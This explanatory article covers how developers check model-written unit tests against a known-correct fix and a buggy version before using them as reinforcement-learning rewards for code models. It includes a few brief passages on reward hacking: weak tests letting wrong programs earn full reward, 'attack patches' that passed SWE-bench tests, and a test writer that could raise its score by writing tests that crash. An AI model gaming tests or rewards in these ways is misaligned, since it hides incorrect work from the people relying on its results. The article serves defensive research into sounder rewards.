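# Checking generated unit tests against a known-correct fix and a buggy version before using them as reinforcement-learning rewards

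## Why generated tests are checked before they pay a reward

Language models learn to write and repair code partly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to favor programs that pass. Another language model often writes the tests, and language models write many bad ones. Developers therefore commonly try each test on a correct program and on one with a known bug before using it in training. They usually keep only the tests that pass on the correct program and fail on the buggy one.

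### From tests to a reward

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, if a function `feb_days(year)` should return the number of days in February of that year, one unit test is `assert feb_days(2024) == 29`. The test passes if the function returns 29 and fails if it returns anything else or crashes. A test suite is a collection of unit tests, and a program passes the suite only if it passes every test.

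Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it settles what to do (here, which program to write) in each situation. After each attempt the policy receives a number, the reward. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, write down the standard version:

$$R(C,T)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C,I)=O \text{ for every } (I,O)\in T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

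C is the program and T is the test suite. Each test consists of an input I and its expected output O, and Exec(C, I) is the program's output on that input. A program that passes 99 tests out of 100 still receives zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this reward in about twenty lines of Python. The code saves the program and its tests to a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1.0 if the test runner reports success. It returns 0.0 for any failure, or if the program is still running after three seconds.

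Xu and colleagues use the rewards to train the policy with a popular algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes several programs for the same problem, and each program's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the policy writes eight programs and two pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, it still scores +1.73, because the score depends only on the rewards, and the policy learns to write more programs like it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula relies on an "assumed ideal" test suite.

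### Why a model writes the tests

Every programming contest problem comes with a hidden test suite that the organisers wrote to catch wrong answers. These suites look like an excellent source of tests, but they are hard to obtain. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, found that the contest site Codeforces does not display a test case in full once it is longer than about 400 characters, which probably hides many of the big inputs that catch slow programs. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, drew on 13 contest platforms and concluded that for most problems the human-written tests are proprietary and impossible to scrape. To measure how good their own generated tests were, they submitted programs to the contest site and waited for the verdicts, but doing this for every program in a training run would take far too long.

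Filtering a public dataset for quality can remove most of its problems. Xu and colleagues kept only 6,318 of the 25,433 problems in the TACO dataset because they required adequate test coverage and at least one working Python solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that writing the missing tests by hand is slow and expensive.

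Open-source software repositories publish their tests, but a bug that users report is by definition one that the existing tests missed. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) measured this in *SWT-Bench*, using a large set of real bug reports from Python projects. The existing test suites averaged about 123 tests and already ran 70% of the lines in the code that the fix would change, but an average of 0.0 tests failed before the fix and passed after it.

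Developers don't always add a test when they fix a bug. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of repository bugs, they accepted only fixes that came with changes to the test files. They dropped that condition for a separate training set to collect many more examples (19,000). That set didn't need tests because they used it to train a model to imitate the developers' fixes. Reinforcement learning does need tests, so when a fix comes without one, someone has to write it, and using a language model is the cheap option.

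### Wrong tests and weak tests

Wang and colleagues use three generated tests for a single problem to illustrate the trouble. One expects an incorrect answer that the model hallucinated. Another expects a correct answer but is so easy that half-finished code passes it. The third is both correct and demanding, so it is the only one suitable for a reward.

With the February function, `assert feb_days(2023) == 29` is a wrong test. Every correct program fails it and goes unrewarded, which is a false reject. `assert feb_days(2024) == 29` is a true statement, but on its own it is a weak test, because a function that returns 29 for every year passes. Rewarding that function is a false accept. (Much of the literature says "false negative" for a false reject and "false positive" for a false accept.)

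A program earns the reward only if it passes every test, so one wrong test among fifty gives every correct program a zero. A weak test does harm only if the bugs it misses get past every other test in the suite. A wrong test can also reward an incorrect program, because a program that makes the same mistake as the test may pass while correct ones fail.

Many bad tests are hard to spot. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the order of the result accepts a function that also reorders the original list. A test that requires a particular order among items with equal keys rejects correct programs, because the task never asked for that order. This second test is overspecified, meaning that it requires a detail the task does not, usually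 because the correct program the test's author had in mind has that detail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a test that requires the exact wording of an error message. Such a test is reasonable for the software's maintainers but wrong as a reward, because the model never saw the wording and can only guess it.

Weak tests also occur in real training runs. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), the report on a coding model that learned both to fix bugs and to write tests for them, describes a generated test for a bug in the web framework Django. The human-written test checked two places in the code, but the generated test checked only one of them and missed a complication that the human test covered. The generated test still passed the reward check for test-writing, although it covered too little to show reliably whether a bug fix works.

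He et al. measure both errors by treating a test suite as a classifier of programs. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, so false accepts lower it. Recall is the share of correct programs that pass, so false rejects lower it. Neither figure is enough alone, since a suite that passes every program has perfect recall even though it catches no incorrect programs.

### Four outcomes on two programs

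Computing precision and recall requires many programs and a trusted verdict on each. Most pipelines run a check that takes much less work and needs only two programs, a reference solution and a buggy version. The reference solution is the program that everyone agrees to treat as correct. In work on repository bugs, it is the code after the developers' own fix, which is called the gold patch. The buggy version is either the code before the fix or code with a bug added on purpose.

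Suppose the buggy `feb_days` treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It then returns 29 for 1900, while the reference solution correctly returns 28, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A test can pass or fail on each version, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Buggy version | Reference solution | Example | What it suggests about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
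| Fails | Passes | `feb_days(1900) == 28` | A fail-to-pass test. It tells the fix from the bug, so keep it. |
| Passes | Passes | `feb_days(2024) == 29` | A pass-to-pass test. It is valid but blind to this bug. It can still guard behaviour that a fix should leave alone. |
| Fails | Fails | `feb_days(2023) == 29` | The test expects a wrong answer, or cannot run at all. |
| Passes | Fails | `feb_days(1900) == 29` | The test has probably taken the bug for the intended behaviour. |

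The reference check requires a test to pass on the reference solution and is meant to catch wrong tests. The bug check requires a test or suite to fail on the buggy version and is meant to catch weak ones. Together they make the two-sided check. The bug check is related to mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

Some of the labels in the table are less reliable than they look, because a test can fail on the buggy version for a reason other than the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025), an automated pipeline for building repository tasks, found tests that could not run on the old code because they needed a function or a dependency that did not exist yet. It calls these tests "error2pass" and judges them unsuitable for a benchmark. A test that calls a function created only by the gold patch will reject any other fix that gives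 the function a different name.

A genuine fail-to-pass test can also accept a wrong program. A program that returns 28 for the year 1900 as a special case and otherwise keeps the old rule passes both of the good tests in the table but gets 2100 wrong. The check uses only two programs, a small sample of all the programs a policy might write. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a suite can pass the two-sided check and still accept incorrect patches or reject correct ones.

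### Where the check came from

The two halves of the check were developed separately. The check against known-correct solutions was in use by 2022, when Li and colleagues at DeepMind released CodeContests, the dataset behind their AlphaCode system. They had too few tests, so they made more by flipping bits, increasing or decreasing integers, and swapping characters in existing test inputs. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They did not require a new test to fail on any incorrect program. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to about 204. To see whether this helped, they read one passing program for each of 50 problems that their model had apparently solved. Before the extra tests, 62% of such programs were wrong. With the new tests, and after they had also dropped problems with too few tests, 4% were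 wrong, though 46% were either wrong or too slow.

SWE-bench introduced that requirement in 2023, along with the term "fail-to-pass". Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its changes, and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This and a filter for installation and runtime errors left 2,294 tasks. A proposed solution counts only if it passes the fail-to-pass tests and a further set of tests, 51 in the median task, which check that the old functionality still works. Humans had written all of these tests, and the before-and-after run was used to select tasks rather than to grade the test writers.

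SWT-Bench (Mündler et al., 2024) reuses the SWE-bench data but asks the model to write the test instead of the fix, then checks the test against the old code and the gold patch. A generated suite succeeds if at least one of its tests goes from failing to passing and none fails on the patched code. Mündler and colleagues also used the generated tests to filter bug fixes from SWE-agent, an automatic coding agent. The fixes that passed the filter were correct more than twice as often as the unfiltered ones, an early sign that generated tests could help judge fixes.

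The models in those experiments are long obsolete (the best one in the original SWE-bench paper solved 1.96% of the tasks), but the procedure is still used. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes a pipeline that installs real repositories automatically and extracts fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests from their issues to make training environments. *TestPrism* (2026), a benchmark for generated tests, took its tasks from sources whose test suites had already been validated, but checked every suite again against both the correct fix and the buggy version.

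### Contest problems and repository bugs

Nearly all of this work happens in one of two settings, and the check looks rather different in each.

In the first setting, the policy solves a stand-alone, contest-style programming problem. The program is a page or two long, and a test is an input and an expected output. Researchers can therefore avoid wrong expected outputs fairly easily, by running the reference solution on each input and using its output instead of the one the test-writing model predicted. The buggy version is harder to get, because a contest problem has no "code before the fix" and researchers have to find wrong programs elsewhere. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) recomputes every expected output from reference code, then runs each test against a pool of faulty programs and keeps only tests that expose a fault. Xu and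 colleagues use the policy's own failed attempts. In the later stage of their training, a generated test earns a reward only if the reference solution passes it and a particular failed attempt does not.

In the other setting, the policy repairs a bug in a real repository. It receives a written issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines in SWE-bench, and must produce a patch, a set of edits to existing files. The gold patches in SWE-bench edit about 33 lines on average. The policy sees neither the gold patch nor the tests. It receives a reward of 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes with its patch applied. The buggy version already exists, because it is the repository before the developers fixed it. Good tests are harder to get. A repository test is ordinary code that can call any function and check any message, so a bad test can't be repaired by recomputing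 an output, and there are far more ways for it to require something the issue never mentioned.

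## Getting a reference solution that can be trusted

The reference check is only as reliable as the reference solution. If the reference for `feb_days` treated 1900 as a leap year, the check would reject the correct test `feb_days(1900) == 28` and keep `feb_days(1900) == 29`. Liang and colleagues point out that the check relies on the reference meeting the requirement and on the test not depending on incidental details of the reference's behavior.

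### Human fixes, contest submissions and model solutions

The strongest reference is usually a fix that a project's maintainers have reviewed and merged, because they decide what the software should do. The fix is already written, so most of the work is getting an old version of the repository to install and run. But a bug normally has only one merged fix, so there is nothing to compare it with, and the merged fix often includes choices that weren't specified in the bug report.

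Accepted contest submissions come next. Each has passed the organisers' hidden tests, so the evidence that it is correct may be even stronger than for a merged fix. They are also plentiful, because contest sites often publish them. He et al. collected three for every AtCoder problem, and 68% of all the problems in their collection had at least one reference solution.

The reliability of these programs depends on where they were published, so He and colleagues rate them by source. They trust accepted AtCoder submissions and the solutions in CodeContests most. They give a medium rating to tutorials on the Chinese site Luogu, where some of the code is incomplete, and to TACO programs that pass TACO's own tests, which are known to let some wrong programs through. They give TACO's remaining programs a low rating. Even so, for 6.62% of the 32,500 problems they tried, every supposedly correct program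 turned out to be wrong.

A language model can write a reference solution for any problem at very little cost. This is the weakest source because no outside judge has accepted the program. The model may also misread the task in the same way as the model that wrote the tests.

### HardTestGen's route from inputs to tests

HardTestGen, a pipeline by He and colleagues, takes its test outputs from human-written programs and uses GPT-4o for nearly everything else. GPT-4o first writes ten small inputs directly. To get larger ones, it writes a Python function that produces random inputs within the problem's limits, and the pipeline runs that function 20 times. When a problem's answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", random inputs might nearly always give "No", so GPT-4o writes a separate function for each category to ensure that a program that always prints "No" can't pass.

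A final batch of inputs targets particular flawed programs. In one AtCoder problem, the task is to find the longest walk to the right along a row of squares without stepping up. A slow program that restarts the walk from every square still finishes in time when the heights are random, because each walk ends after a step or two, but it times out on a row of 100,000 steadily descending squares.

GPT-4o also writes a validator, a function that rejects any input breaking the problem's rules. The prompt lets it skip rules that would take too long to check, so some illegal inputs can get through.

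The pipeline then collects up to eight human-written programs, prioritizing the more reliable sources, and runs each on every input. If two programs give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, He and colleagues accept the pair, and the inputs with their agreed outputs become the tests. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem. The procedure shows only that two supposedly correct programs give the same answer to a test, and no step compares that answer with the problem statement.

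### What agreement can and can't catch

Suppose that two references each give a wrong answer on a share p of the inputs, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the answer is always yes or no, so two wrong answers always match. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is then

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

If p is 5%, about 0.3% of the agreed answers are wrong. The share is smaller for longer outputs, because unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same wrong number. But if half of each program's mistakes come from a misreading that both programmers share, about 2.7% of the agreed answers are wrong, so the second program has removed less than half of the errors.

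Accepted programs for the same problem may well share mistakes. They all passed the same hidden tests, so a gap in those tests could let the same bug through in several of them. HardTestGen also requires only two programs to agree, not a majority. Eight programs make 28 pairs, and one pair with the same bug could be enough to get a wrong answer accepted.

Programs written by a single model also share misreadings of the task. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) tests a method on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The method samples several programs for each problem, groups those that behave alike, and treats a large group as a sign of correctness. With GPT-4o, only four problems had a wrong program above the confidence threshold, and in all four the model had misunderstood the task. Adding one clarifying sentence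 to each of those four descriptions led GPT-4o to produce correct programs with high agreement.

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) check each input separately for agreement between reference solutions. They start from problems with at least two reference solutions and filter them by running those solutions on the existing tests, which leaves 28,315 problems. A model writes code that generates 80 ordinary inputs and 20 extreme ones. Two reference solutions then run on every input under the contest's time and memory limits, and an input is kept only if their outputs match. When inputs fail, the model gets the error messages and corrects its generator, for at most three rounds.

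Klear-CodeTest treats an input as bad when two reference solutions disagree on it, instead of using a model-written validator. Fu and colleagues chose this method because they found that some inputs pass every format check and still make the solutions disagree. The method misses an illegal input if both solutions happen to agree on it, and a correct program from the policy could fail on that input.

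Dropping the inputs on which references disagree can also weaken the suite. Suppose that one reference for `feb_days` is correct and the other treats every fourth year as a leap year. They differ only in century years that are not divisible by 400. There are three of these in every 400 years, so the references agree on 99.25% of randomly chosen years and easily meet HardTestGen's threshold. But those century years are the only inputs that expose the bug, and without them the suite would accept any program with the four-year rule. It would be better to set the disputed inputs aside and find out which reference is right.

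*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) describes a stricter rule for CodeContests problems. At least three accepted submissions must first reproduce every expected output on a sample of up to 80 stored tests. A new input then counts only if at least two of these references finish and all that finish give the same output. A wrong answer can be accepted only if every reference that finishes produces it, but a single faulty reference can cause a good test to be rejected.

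### A strong model as a stand-in reference

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built a training set without any human-written references. They took 124,000 Python questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a self-contained problem and generate about 20 tests for it, including the expected outputs. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote one program for each question. They deleted every test that this program failed, and dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests because they might be too ambiguous. The original datasets included programs, but the final training set doesn't use them.

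A test "passes" here when the output GPT-4o-mini predicted matches what Qwen's program returned. A match is useful evidence because one model predicted the answer and the other wrote code to compute it. It doesn't show that either model interpreted the question correctly.

The damage depends on which inputs Qwen's program gets wrong. If it is wrong on almost all of them, it fails most of the good tests and the question is usually dropped. If it is wrong only on unusual inputs, the correct tests for those inputs are removed and the easy ones remain, so a policy with the same bug can get full reward. Both models date from 2024. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes would have the same effect.

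He and colleagues tried another approach for problems without a human solution, based on an earlier system called ALGO. They ask a model for a slow program that tries every possibility, since such a program is easier to get right than a fast one. Their example is a card game in which each wildcard can become any of seven letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't solve the problem directly, but it could write a program that tries every substitution, and that program's outputs were all correct. The program becomes too slow beyond about ten cards, so the model has to keep the test inputs small. It writes ten small inputs, plus one of maximum size. The correct output for the largest input is unknown, so a program only has to finish in time on it.

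On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 sample programs each, the resulting tests accepted 17.67% of the incorrect programs, compared with 32.49% for Zeng and colleagues' method, and rejected 2.19% of the correct ones, compared with 2.59%. Most of the improvement came from catching more incorrect programs, which He and colleagues attribute to the harder inputs. Neither kind of stand-in reference caused many false rejects, but contest problems have unusually precise descriptions, and false rejects could be more common on tasks with looser ones.

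### Problems with many right answers

For many problems, comparing two outputs as text gives the wrong verdict because more than one output is correct. In one Codeforces problem, the program receives a range of whole numbers and must print two different numbers from it, one of which divides the other. For the range from 1 to 10, "1 2" and "3 9" are both right. Two correct references can disagree on every input, and the agreement rule would then drop the whole problem. A pipeline that accepted only one reference's answer would reject most correct programs.

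Problems with several valid answers need an output judge, a small program that decides whether an output is acceptable. In He and colleagues' dataset, 25.4% of the problems need one, and Fu and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers.

GPT-4o writes HardTestGen's judges. Some only have to sort two lists before comparing them, or allow for rounding. He et al. give the example of a division problem that allows an error of 0.001, where TACO's tests reject a correct program because they compare text and the number of decimal places differs. For harder problems, the judge has to check whether the answer itself is valid. If the task is to direct the edges of a graph without creating a cycle, the judge uses the reference output to determine whether a solution exists, then checks the candidate's graph for cycles.

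For the problem about divisors, the judge ignores the reference output and checks only whether the candidate's numbers meet the conditions. Agreement between references means little here, because the judge looks at only one of the two outputs and the verdict depends entirely on the judge being right.

The judge also stays in use during training, where any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the reward. Fu and colleagues tested model-written judges on 700 problems that need one, and counted a judge as valid if it passed more than 95 of 100 tests. Only 334 of the first attempts qualified. After a model reviewed and corrected the judges, 426 were valid, which still left 39% of the problems without a valid judge.

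### Wrong references and incomplete tasks

Even small, heavily used benchmarks have contained wrong references. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds many generated tests to existing benchmarks and takes the expected outputs from reference solutions. Its developers rewrote HumanEval's references, compared the outputs of the old and new versions, and found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten references had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One faulty reference, which was supposed to check whether a date is valid, rejected 12-31-1999. If a pipeline used that reference to compute the expected output for this date, the resulting test would reject every program that handles the date correctly.

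The EvalPlus reference solutions also needed corrections. The EvalPlus change log for 2024 lists improved reference solutions for three tasks in MBPP+, its extended version of the Python benchmark MBPP, and the removal of 21 broken tasks. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) still excluded one HumanEval task and one MBPP task because their reference solutions failed the tasks' own hidden tests in that study's setup.

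Sometimes the reference is reasonable and the task description is incomplete. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove programs correct or find inputs that break them. The system found counterexamples to six reference solutions, all using inputs that the task descriptions didn't rule out. One description reads "Return 2^n modulo p" without saying that p must be positive or that n can't be negative. A generated test with a negative n can pass the reference check because the reference still returns a value, but the description doesn't specify what value the policy's code should return.

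In repository work, the missing information is often a name or a message. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. In 10% of them, the issue lacked information needed for a solution, such as function names or exact strings. The gold patch contains the missing detail, so the reference check can't detect a test that requires it.

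One remedy is to add the missing details to the task, as the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro does with written requirements and interfaces. This makes the task fairer but also changes it, because the policy now works from a prepared specification instead of the original bug report. SWE-Bench Pro acknowledges that its tests can still reject valid solutions.

### Finding bad references before training

The easiest precaution is to run every reference solution on its own tests in the software environment that training will use. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a scientific programming benchmark, began with this step. In five subproblems, the expected values changed although the reference code was identical, because newer software computed different results. A developer who stores expected outputs and later upgrades a library could have the same problem.

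This step misses a reference that makes the same mistake as its tests. Catching that mistake requires a second implementation, as in the HumanEval audit, and new inputs on which the two versions might differ. Comparing them works well for short functions, but someone would have to write a second fix for every repository bug.

For repository tasks, it is more practical to read the issue, the fix and the tests side by side. Lu and colleagues had a language model do this for 1,144 tasks and removed those whose official tests were weak or depended on implementation details. *CodeAssay* (2026) used a stricter standard of evidence. Its auditor tried to break each reference solution, looked for behaviour that the description didn't state, and had to reproduce every counterexample before recording it. Seven references failed or contradicted their own tests, and five had a reproducible security flaw.

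The requirement to reproduce a counterexample matters because a model's objection to a reference is hard to interpret on its own. In *Pramana* (2026), groups of model reviewers flagged supposedly correct programs at rates that differed by about 40 percentage points between MBPP and HumanEval. Part of the gap seems to come from real defects in MBPP's references that its tests don't exercise. But the prompt may also have suited one benchmark better, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

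A task can often be repaired if its only fault is a missing rule about inputs. *HarnessLLM* (2025) cites an MBPP+ task that asks for the longest palindromic subsequence of a string without saying that the string can't be empty. A model added input rules to the descriptions and adapted the references to match. The researchers then kept only the references that still passed the original tests. Those tests are important because a model that edits both the description and the reference could make them agree on the wrong behaviour.

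Careful human review finds errors that automated checks miss, but it is expensive. *AuXSpec* (2026), a benchmark for turning program descriptions into formal specifications, reports that a review of all 300 reference problems confirmed errors in 22, including ten faulty reference programs. Human reviewers found 21 of the 22, and the researchers found the last one only when they tried to prove the program correct.

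## Running the tests on the fixed and the buggy version

Once there is a reference solution, the check consists of running the generated tests on the fixed and buggy versions of the code and comparing the results. Many mistakes in this procedure are easy to miss because they produce a plausible wrong answer instead of an error message.

Take a website that shows k items on each page. The function `page_count(n, k)` should return the number of pages that n items need, which is n/k rounded up. The reference solution returns `-(-n // k)`. Python's `//` operator divides and rounds down, and the two minus signs make it round up instead. The buggy version returns `n // k`, so it forgets the last page whenever that page is only partly full. A language model has written four tests:

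- Test A expects `page_count(10, 3)` to be 4.
- Test B expects `page_count(9, 3)` to be 3.
- Test C expects `page_count(10, 3)` to be 3.
- Test D expects `page_count(10, 3)` to be 4, like A, but imports the function from a module that doesn't exist.

### Preparing the two versions

The developer needs two clean copies of the repository in the same software environment, one from before the fix and one with the gold patch applied. The developer then adds the same generated tests to both. Lu and colleagues reset the code between runs, because a test can leave behind files or cached results that change the outcome of the next run. They also require the generated tests to be in a separate folder and leave existing files unchanged, so that the tests can't conflict with the patch.

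Other pipelines take the tests as a diff, a list of line-by-line edits to existing files, and the diff may fail to apply. Mündler and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4 for a standard diff, the result applied for only 48.6% of the issues. A standard diff needs exact line numbers and word-for-word copies of the code to be changed. With a simpler format, in which the model inserts or rewrites a whole function, the figure rose to 89.5%. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a test that never reached the repository is still missing rather than failing.

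The gold patch has to apply in full. A patch consists of hunks, which are blocks of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them to show where each block belongs. If the code around a hunk has changed, `git apply` may fail to place the hunk, and by default it then refuses the whole patch. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often the tests in public coding environments accept wrong patches, then uses a language model to write extra tests that block those patches. It reports that a script for re-checking the new tests ran `git apply --reject || true`. The `--reject` option overrides the default by applying the hunks that fit and dropping the rest, and `|| true` hides the error, so the tests ran on partly patched code.

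Plain `git apply` failed on all 25 attack patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. SWE-bench's own software had applied them with a more permissive tool. Rajan's corrected script tries `git apply` first, falls back on the more permissive tool if that fails, and stops with an error if neither works.

Suppose the gold patch for `page_count` doesn't apply and nobody notices. Both copies then contain the buggy `n // k`. Test A fails on both and looks wrong, while C passes on both and looks valid, so the reference check rejects A, the good test, and keeps C, the bad one. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training software agents, found 126 gold patches in public datasets that didn't apply. It also found another 1,652 tasks in which the reference patch did not make the task's own tests pass.

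Rajan's other silent fault involved the incorrect patches that the new tests were supposed to block. The script looked up each patch by its position in a results file, but a later, larger experiment had regenerated that file, so the positions now pointed to different patches. Three runs used the old positions, and 19 of the 20 patches they targeted differed from the ones Rajan had verified. The model wrote tests against these unintended patches, everything ran normally, and the number of successful repairs partly reflected the mix-up. Storing a checksum of each patch with its verdict and comparing it before every run would have caught the error.

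Running the project's official tests on both versions can reveal that one was badly prepared. Mündler and colleagues did this with SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks and had to exclude 311, mainly because of problems with the test suites. Some Django tests made web requests that occasionally returned a server error, a setup tool blocked other programs that the Sphinx tests needed, and slow SymPy tests ran out of time. The same problems would have affected any generated test for those tasks.

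### Running each test more than once

Flaky tests can give different results on unchanged code. Suppose the model writes a fifth test, E, which picks a random n from 1 to 300 and checks that `page_count(n, 3)` equals `n // 3 + 1`. This value is correct unless n is a multiple of 3, so E passes on the reference two times out of three. It always fails on the buggy version. If each version is run once, E therefore has a two-in-three chance of looking like a fail-to-pass test. If it were then used in training, a third of all correct programs would fail it and lose the reward.

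If a test passes on the reference with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes r times in a row is

$$p^r$$

With five runs, E passes every run 13% of the time, and with ten runs, 1.7% of the time. Rarer failures are much harder to catch. A test that fails one run in a hundred still passes all ten runs about 90% of the time, and a suite with twenty such tests would reject a correct program in about 18% of runs.

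Repeating a test also helps only if the runs differ in whatever makes the test unstable. Ten runs on an idle machine won't expose a test that times out on a busy one, and machines are often busy during training. For a test like E, it is better to fix the random seed, the starting value that determines the random choices. E then becomes an ordinary test of one n, and the reference check can show whether its expected answer is right.

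Lu and colleagues re-run a suite whose outcomes are inconsistent and give it no credit if the inconsistency persists. Rajan uses a simpler rule when comparing patches with the reference, running the reference code twice on every input and skipping any input on which the two results differ. This check can easily miss random behavior, since an input that produces one of two results with equal probability passes half the time.

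### Pass, fail or no verdict

SWT-Bench counts a test as passing if it raises no error and as failing if it raises any error, including one caused by bad syntax in the test. Under this definition, D fails on both versions, although its failures give no information about how `page_count` behaves.

Lu and colleagues add a third outcome, "unresolved", for runs that don't yield a usable verdict, such as those with missing output or only infrastructure errors. A suite passes if all its tests pass, and fails if the run finishes and at least one test shows a stable behavioural failure, meaning that the program did the wrong thing. Everything else is unresolved. With this third outcome, the results for the five tests are as follows.

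| Test | Buggy version | Reference solution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (10, 3) gives 4 | Fail | Pass | Keep it, since it detects the bug |
| B: (9, 3) gives 3 | Pass | Pass | Keep it alongside A |
| C: (10, 3) gives 3 | Pass | Fail | Delete it |
| D: wrong import | No verdict | No verdict | Repair the import or delete it |
| E: random n | Fail | Varies between runs | Delete it, or fix the seed and check again |

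In SWEPatchTest, Lu and colleagues' benchmark, an unresolved run earns no credit but still counts in the total. If a test suite is run on ten wrong patches, rejects six and crashes on the other four, it scores 60%. Leaving out the crashes would give it 100%, and a test writer could then improve its score by writing tests that crash on difficult cases.

Rajan's pipeline did not originally count errored or skipped tests as failures. It ran 111 generated tests on gold patches and discarded those that failed, which were 61.9% of the tests with a clear result. Three other tests stopped with an error and the runner skipped three more. These six went on to the next stage, where a language model judged whether each test would block its target. Over the three runs that used this check, Rajan could not verify 26 of the judge's favourable verdicts by execution, and 18 of those were for tests that had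 errored or been skipped. Rajan now recommends counting both outcomes as failures.

*Arctic-SWE* records such cases separately. It lists 583 tasks as impossible to measure reliably, not as bad tasks. These include 321 whose suites did not run or could not load, and 69 in which the gold code failed its own suite. The reasoning is that if the reference is known to be good, a mismatch more often means the pipeline has misread the suite. This is compatible with Rajan's advice, because neither policy lets an unmeasured test into training. The separate record is worth the small extra effort because it shows the developer which failures may be worth repairing.

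### Failing for the wrong reason

A test that cannot run always fails on the buggy version, so a developer who ran only the bug check would count D as a success. The reference run catches D, because D fails there too. It does not catch an "error2pass" test, which fails to run only on the buggy version. In one example from *SWE-Factory*, an import error stopped the test runner while it was still collecting the tests, so no test ran, but the before-and-after results looked like fail-to-pass. *SWE-Factory* otherwise found that the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, was good enough for deciding whether a task goes from failing to passing, but comparing only failure with success can't show why the first run failed.

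Broken tests make up a large share of the failures. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, ran two test-writing tools with two small OpenAI models and manually classified the 435 failures among 994 generated tests. They called 258 mechanical, including 120 errors in the test environment and 101 incorrect uses of a library. Another 158 tests were badly implemented because they checked the wrong thing, supplied the wrong input or never triggered the bug. Only 19 failed because the model had misunderstood the requirements.

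Those proportions depend heavily on the tool and the model. OpenHands, a general coding agent, produced environment errors in 81 of 196 tests with the older GPT-4o-mini, but in 34 of 464 with GPT-5-mini. AssertFlip, a specialised tool, produced none in 71 tests with the older model and five in 263 with the newer one. Both models are well behind current models, so the categories are more useful than the rates.

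AssertFlip avoids most environment errors by first writing a test that passes on the buggy code and then reversing its assertion, the line that states the expected result. Test C passes on the buggy code, so its imports and setup must work. The reversed version of C requires `page_count(10, 3)` to be anything except 3, so it fails on the buggy version and passes on the reference. It is weaker than A, though, because it would also accept a program that returns 5. Filippelli and colleagues point out that AssertFlip also produces far fewer tests than OpenHands.

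The type of error a test raises is a poor guide to why it failed. One Django bug report describes a crash in the `loaddata` command when a table's name is an SQL keyword, so a good test for it should crash on the buggy version. The generated test did crash, but only because it had never created the table it needed. An assertion error, which means the program returned something unexpected, is not conclusive either. In *Echo* (2026), a study of a system that writes tests from bug reports, assertion errors were the most common reason generated tests failed on the fixed code, followed by missing modules and import errors. Most of the tests with assertion errors had not reproduced the reported behaviour correctly.

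Rajan examined six generated tests that failed on the gold patch even though a language model had endorsed them. Every one had a specific mistake:

- One used a class under a name that the test file had not imported.
- One passed the same keyword argument twice.
- One created a record in one database and tried to rename it in another.
- One expected a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them.
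- One expected a parameter to have a default value that the gold patch does not give it.
- One expected a call to succeed where the software raises an error by design.

The last of these stops with an error, as a broken import would. But the cause is a wrong assumption about what the software should do, so changing the environment would not fix it.

The log usually contains enough information to distinguish the cases. When A runs on the buggy version, the log should show that the runner found the test, called `page_count`, and got 3 where the test expected 4, which matches the reported bug. The log for D ends at the import. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system for building repository benchmarks, gives a language model rules for reading such logs. The model has to check that the runner started and finished, printed the test names, and ran all the intended tests. Missing libraries and runner crashes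 count as a broken environment, but a test failure caused by a missing password or graphics card does not.

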